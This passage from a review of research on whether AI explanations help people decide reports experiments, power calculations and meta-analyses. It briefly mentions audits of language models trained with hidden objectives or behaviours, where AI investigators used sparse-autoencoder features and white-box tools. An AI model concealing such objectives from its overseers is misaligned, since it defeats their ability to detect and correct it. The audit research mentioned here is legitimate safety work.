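An explanation can't help someone who ignores it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion, with an explanation in most groups, and then gave a final answer. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the people who had already passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow the instruction. People also spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

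The 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, which suggests they were not just clicking through.

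A later analysis of the data found that people paid less attention when the AI agreed with them, taking about half as long over their final answer as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means people are least likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

Longer explanations held people's attention but did not necessarily make them better at telling when the AI was right. People without experience of AI who saw explanations in full sentences switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of disagreements when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as ideas for a new experiment than as findings.

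Unread explanations also make real benefits harder to detect. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 70% to 80% when they read it, but they read it in only 30% of cases. Their average accuracy is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 70% = 73%, so researchers have to detect a difference of three percentage points instead of ten.

### How many people a test needs

For two groups with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

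$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With accuracies of 70% and 73%, the formula gives about 3,550 decisions per group.

If each person makes 20 decisions, that might seem to require 178 people per group. But some people are better at the task than others, so 20 decisions from one person are less informative than one decision from each of 20 people. If $m$ is the number of decisions per person and $\rho$ the correlation between one person's decisions, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of

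$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

A correlation of only 0.05 means that people's underlying accuracies typically differ from the average by about ten percentage points. If each person makes 20 decisions, this correlation multiplies the number of decisions needed by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs 3,550 × 1.95 ≈ 6,920 decisions, or about 346 people. Asking each person for 100 decisions would still require about 211 people per group and would tire them more.

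Ignoring this correlation can also make a result look more certain than it is. In Buçinca and colleagues' real nutrition task, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answer (p=0.02). Their test treated 2,016 decisions by 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people were in the group without explanations. If the correlation were 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12. The researchers repeated the experiment and reported the same main results, which is better evidence than the original p-value.

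### Rare errors need even larger experiments

Only the model's wrong outputs provide evidence about error-catching. If the model is right 90% of the time, a person who makes 20 decisions sees just two errors. With the same power, significance level and correlation as before, the numbers become:

| Change to detect | Errors each person sees | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught rise from 70% to 73% | 2 | about 1,860 |
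| Errors caught rise from 70% to 73% | 1 | about 3,550 |
| Errors caught rise from 70% to 80% | 2 | about 150 |

Most of the experiments with people described so far could therefore have detected only large changes in how often people caught model errors. Researchers can include more errors, as Carton and colleagues did with toxic comments, but people may then trust the model less than they would in normal use.

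Recruiting more people doesn't help if they all see the same few errors, as in the law experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Suppose an explanation makes some of a model's mistakes easier to notice and others harder, and its effect varies across mistakes with a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment with eight mistakes would then have a margin of error of about 1.96 × 15 / √8 ≈ 10 points on the average effect, even with a million participants. Reducing the margin of error to three points would require about 96 different mistakes.

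### Simulated users as a first screen

Because such experiments are expensive, researchers can test only a few explanations on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using simulated users to choose which ones to test. These simulated users, called agents, are similar to the simulated fraud analyst that Martin and colleagues trained. Each agent is trained to answer the same question as the participants, using the same information. If the agent does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains little that would help a person answer that question.

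The researchers compared agents with people on several questions, such as whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. Another was whether the model's training data had a fault like the one planted by Kaur and colleagues, who replaced the real ages of some high earners with an average age. Each figure for people comes from 20 crowd workers.

| Explanation | Effect of a feature: agent | Effect of a feature: people | Fault in the data: agent | Fault in the data: people |
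|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |

The explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most. LIME was best for the first question, while SHAP and the additive model were better for the second, so the best method depends on what people will use it for. The researchers also used the agents to help design the display. The agents could not reliably identify the data fault from SHAP scores for ten cases but did so almost perfectly with 100 or more, so the researchers showed people plots of 1,000 cases.

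However, explanations that work for an agent may not work for people. People were right only about two thirds of the time with explanations that let the agents answer every question correctly. Agents don't get bored or misread a plot, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. An agent can also learn from its training examples to disregard a misleading explanation, so its results may not show that the explanation would harm people. Simulated users are therefore more useful for deciding what to test with people than for replacing those tests.

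### What a convincing study reports

A study that claims an explanation helps people, or that it doesn't, should report:

- who took part, how closely their task resembles the intended use, and how often the model is wrong in the experiment and in practice;
- how people did with the prediction and its confidence alone, and with a placebo explanation;
- people's accuracy on right and wrong outputs separately, and how many different wrong outputs they saw;
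- evidence that the explanation was accurate, that it contained something useful for the task, and that people read and understood it;
- the smallest effect the researchers planned to detect, and confidence intervals that allow for repeated decisions by the same person and about the same case;
- which comparisons the researchers had registered in advance.

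## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table takes one main experiment from each of the eight cases.

| Case | Who took part | What they saw | Comparison | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | 3,800 lay people in four experiments | The model's coefficients | Same model, coefficients hidden | Corrected a badly mispriced apartment less, unless they had priced it beforehand or read a warning |
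| Reviews and law questions (Bansal and colleagues) | 1,626 crowd workers | Highlighted words or short arguments | Prediction with confidence | No significant change in accuracy |
| Card fraud (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | 3 professional analysts | Lists of influential features | Risk score alone | No significant change in money lost |
| Respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat maps over X-rays | Scores alone | Recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost to a biased model, not significant |
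| Data science (Kaur and colleagues, 2024) | 119 practitioners | Plots of how the model uses its features | Ordinary programming notebook | Answers 17% less accurate, in a fifth of the time |
| Defective image classifiers (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) | 200 people, half of whom had trained a model | Saliency maps, concept scores or influential training images | Predictions alone | Rejected the faulty model only with concept scores and a warning |
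| Language models' reasoning (Fernandes and colleagues) | 559 people | Summaries of the reasoning | Answer alone | No significant change in problems solved |
| Hidden behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | AI agents investigating 56 models | White-box tools | Chat alone | Found more only in the easiest of four groups of models |

In most of these experiments, the explanation showed what the model had relied on, and people had to work out whether that made the answer right or wrong. The cases differ in how much the participants knew, how visible the fault was and how much room they had to improve. Eight chosen experiments can't show how often explanations help, and several are well known because their results were surprising.

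### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since the experiments use different scales, researchers divide each difference between two groups by the standard deviation of people's scores, which gives a standardised mean difference. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points between the groups.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled classification experiments from nine articles. People with explanations did much better than people with no model, but hardly better than people who saw only the model's predictions. The difference between explanations and predictions alone was 0.07 standard deviations, which is less than one point of accuracy if the standard deviation is 10 points.

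Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, so the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which every group with a model saw its confidence, contributed only to the comparison with unaided people. The effects also varied a lot around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, so an explanation could help or harm substantially.

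Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27. In the comparison with predictions alone, which covered 7,706 participants, the additional gain from explanations was again small. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so weak methods may account for part of even that small gain. The gain did not differ significantly among explanations that listed features, showed examples or described what would change the prediction.

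Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, studied the broader question of whether people and AI do better together than apart. Their 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The new one covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | What it pooled | Effect (95% interval) |
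|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explanation against prediction alone | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explanation against no model | 33 comparisons, 5,083 people | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | 370 effect sizes | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against the better of the two | 370 effect sizes | −0.23 |
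| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against person alone | 1,955 effect sizes | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against the better of the two | 171 effect sizes | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both meta-analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison slightly exaggerates the shortfall because, when people and AI are equally good, the higher of their two measured scores is usually a little too high by chance. With 50 people per group and an equally noisy score for the AI, the error would be about 0.08, which is too small to explain an effect of −0.35.

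The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reports that explanations did not significantly improve decisions in the 2024 data. In the 2026 data, AI that gave explanations was associated with larger gains over unaided people (p=0.002). But this association comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such associations without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat them as hypotheses for future experiments. The association also doesn't show whether people did better with an explanation than with the same AI's answer alone. The meta-analyses by Schemmer and Haag did examine that question.

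### Can the person check the answer?

If the average effect of explanations is near zero but individual effects vary widely, it is useful to ask when explanations help. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help when they let a person verify the model's answer, and that knowing how the model reached the answer is not enough.

This fits the factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues and their second experiment, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Heat maps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points compared with the AI's output alone (p=0.010). In both tasks the map marked a place where a trained person could look and often settle the question, whereas the fraud analysts had no similar place to check.

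The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues fit this pattern less well, because heat maps hardly helped them even when the maps highlighted bone instead of lung. This may be because the maps let them check which parts of the X-ray the model relied on, but not whether its answer was correct. A clinician who dismissed the model's score still had to decide from the X-ray and the patient's symptoms whether the patient had pneumonia.

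*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that were unusually easy to check. It used concept bottleneck models, the same kind of model that Enouen and Galhotra repaired. In one experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. One concept was the total value of the player's cards, which anyone can check by adding up the cards. Some players could also correct a concept and watch the recommended move change.

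| Model | Players' accuracy with the advice alone | Players' accuracy with concepts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts raised players' accuracy across the two models, but the groups had only about 13 people each, and the reported p-value (0.042) comes from a one-sided test. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.08. Players who corrected concepts did not do significantly better than players who didn't (p=0.27). The more accurate model chose the best move about 99% of the time in tests, so even the players who saw its concepts would have done better by copying its moves.

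A player can confirm that her cards add up to 15 and still not know whether to take another. The same problem affected 12 people with expertise in dermatology who used a similar model to diagnose skin lesions. Seven of them made 93 changes to the model's concepts, such as whether a lesion was scaly. These changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the experts would have.

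So checkability seems to matter most when people can check the answer itself. This idea needs a more precise test, because it is easy to decide after a failed experiment that the explanation wasn't checkable. Researchers could first show people right and wrong answers and measure how quickly and accurately they tell them apart, with and without the explanation. If the idea is correct, explanations that help with this should also help in the full decision task.

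### Is checking worth the effort?

An answer may be checkable in principle but take too long to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes, in which an AI suggested an exit. Tracing a route through a large maze takes much longer than checking one already drawn. They found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze.

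The argument treats overreliance as partly a sensible choice. Suppose a model is wrong with probability $q$, a check catches a mistake with probability $d$, and avoiding a mistake is worth $b$. Checking pays when

$$q \times d \times b > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the check. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, a check that catches half its mistakes, and a bonus of 25 cents per correct answer, checking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 25 = 2.5 cents. Someone who values her time at $12 an hour should spend at most 7.5 seconds on it. She should read a five-second explanation and skip a 20-second one.

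This would explain why participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues often spent less than five seconds on an explanation. It also fits the beer review case, where people could already check the labels easily by reading the reviews.

Effort doesn't explain the clinicians' results well, because they needed only a glance to see that a heat map missed the lungs. It also doesn't explain why some people in the study by Baer and colleagues apparently misread even perfect heat maps, since making an explanation quicker to read won't help people who misunderstand it.

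In the maze, an explanation is plainly wrong if its line runs through a wall. A short written argument for a wrong answer may have no such visible flaw, so people can read it quickly and become more confident in that answer.

### What an ideal reader would gain

A third account is that an explanation can't improve a decision if it gives people no information that they aren't already using. *Explanations are a Means to an End* makes this precise by comparing people with an ideal reader, who knows how every possible piece of evidence relates to the truth and always makes the best decision on the evidence available.

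Take the task of sorting hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with one point for each correct answer. The calculation then has four steps:

1. **Find the baseline.** An ideal reader who sees no reviews but knows that half are fake can score only 50%.
2. **Find the benchmark.** The same reader sees each review, works out how likely it is to be fake, and chooses the better answer. Suppose this gives 90%. The reviews then contain 40 points' worth of useful information.
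3. **See what people leave unused.** Suppose people who see the review and the model's prediction, but no explanation, score 60%. They have used 10 of the 40 points, so an explanation could add at most 30.
4. **Measure the effect.** If another group also sees the explanation and scores 66%, it has gained 6 of those 30 points.

In general, the ideal reader's average score with evidence $V$ is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

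where $s$ is the truth, $a$ is the decision and $u(a,s)$ is its score. The inner part is the expected score of a decision given the evidence. The reader picks the decision for which this is highest, and the outer part averages over all the evidence that might turn up.

An explanation $z$ of the usual kind is computed from the input $x$ and the model's prediction $\hat{y}$. An ideal reader who has both gains nothing from it:

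$$R_{x,\hat{y},z} = R_{x,\hat{y}}$$

Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who earns more than $50,000. The explanation for one approval is that the applicant earns $60,000. An ideal reader who has seen the application already knows how likely similar applicants are to repay, and repeating the income doesn't change that. The model's decision adds no information either, because it is computed from the same application.

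Unlike ideal readers, real people overlook details and don't know exactly how each one relates to the truth, so an explanation can still help them by directing their attention. The proof shows that any benefit must come from helping people use evidence they already have. If a person also knows something the model doesn't, such as what a patient looks like, the benchmark has to include that knowledge.

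The researchers applied this method to two earlier experiments. On the hotel reviews from Lai and Tan's study, people who saw the predictions without explanations had used only about a fifth of the available information, so explanations could still help a lot. Showing heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar examples raised it by 8. On the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the explanations offered almost no information that people weren't already using, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment.

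That is a useful result, but they already knew how both experiments had turned out. They also left out the law questions, where people had much more room to improve and the explanations still failed. Random heat maps are another problem for the account, because neither useful information nor easier checking explains why they raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), most of the gain from real heat maps. They apparently did so by making people agree with the model more often.

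An explanation can also contain useful information that the person or model reading it doesn't use. In a test based on Anthropic's hidden-objective study, a language model stood in for the human investigator and judged whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Three features from a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the information needed to decide. Showing the investigator those three features improved its accuracy by only 2 points, and showing it five improved accuracy by 4. The benchmark can rule out explanations that contain no useful information, but it can't show that people will benefit from the rest.

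*Explanations are a Means to an End* also disputes Fok and Weld's account, arguing that a useful explanation need not reveal the answer. For example, a warning that the model is unreliable could lead a doctor to rely more on her own knowledge. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Fok and Weld's account can include some explanations that don't reveal the answer but help people verify it. A heat map of a circuit board doesn't show by itself whether the board is faulty, but it lets a worker check by looking at the board. A general warning is harder to fit into their account.

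There is some evidence that information about reliability helps. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
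| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they also scored slightly higher than the AI alone. Judging from the reported spread of scores, the 3.5-point gain from adding confidence to the prediction is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for that gain is only borderline. The confidence and the record on similar people gave participants information about each case that the prediction didn't.

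The reliability figures helped only when they were right. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four had low reliability figures and four had misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only predictions, people who also saw the figures rejected more of the first four mistakes but accepted more of the other four.

### Did fairness explanations make parole decisions fairer?

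Most experiments measure accuracy, but an explanation could also help people treat groups more equally. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole based on a candidate's photograph, personal details and criminal record. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both the advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group.

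The simulated AI's advice was right half the time, and the charts came from a random number generator, so neither gave participants any useful information about a candidate. Participants' accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, as the information account would predict.

But the gaps in participants' accuracy between male and female candidates, and between Black and white candidates, were less than half as large with fairness charts as when people decided alone. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each participant's gaps, regardless of which group each gap favoured, and conclude that the charts made people fairer.

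The number of decisions could explain this result. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts. Someone with no bias at all will still do better on one group than on the other by chance, and the fewer decisions she makes, the larger this gap tends to be. For a person with accuracy $p$ who judges $n$ candidates from each group, the average size of the gap is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

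With $p=0.6$, the results are:

| Condition | Candidates per group | Gap expected by chance | Gap by sex | Gap by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27.6 points | 24.5 points | 26.6 points |
| With advice | 8 | 19.5 points | 17.2 points | 16.7 points |
| With advice and fairness chart | 16 | 13.8 points | 11.0 points | 11.1 points |

The gaps in the experiment follow the pattern we would expect from 48 people who had no bias and did not respond to the charts. The researchers' other fairness measures have the same problem because they also use the size of the gap regardless of its direction. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. They could address the problem by comparing the same number of decisions in each condition. As it stands, the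 experiment is not good evidence that fairness explanations work, so an account of when explanations help does not need to explain its results.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

If people don't check an answer they have already seen, one remedy is to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more from the designs.

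Later results are mixed on whether it helps people to answer before they see the model's answer. The harm from visible coefficients disappeared when people priced the apartments first, although that experiment also changed what was on the screen. In the trial on heart sounds, people who answered first were no better at resisting a failing model. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, students solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer, and reading its explanations did not lead them to correct more of its errors.

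Deciding before seeing the model's answer can protect only the right answers that people would have reached by themselves. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 cases and a person's first answer is right on 12 of those 20. If she always keeps her own answer, she avoids those 12 mistakes but loses the model's help on the other 80 cases. If she always defers to the model, she gains nothing from having answered first. A checkable explanation could help her tell when to keep her own answer, but neither deciding first nor having an explanation seems to be enough alone. The participants in the heart-sound trial had formed independent opinions, but they had no explanation to help them decide whether to keep them.

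People and AI can also do different parts of the job. In the data Vaccaro and colleagues collected, experiments that divided the work this way had better results relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (p=0.031). That association is exploratory, and how the work is divided may matter a lot. When Shi and colleagues had a model split questions into subtasks, people caught fewer of its mistakes.
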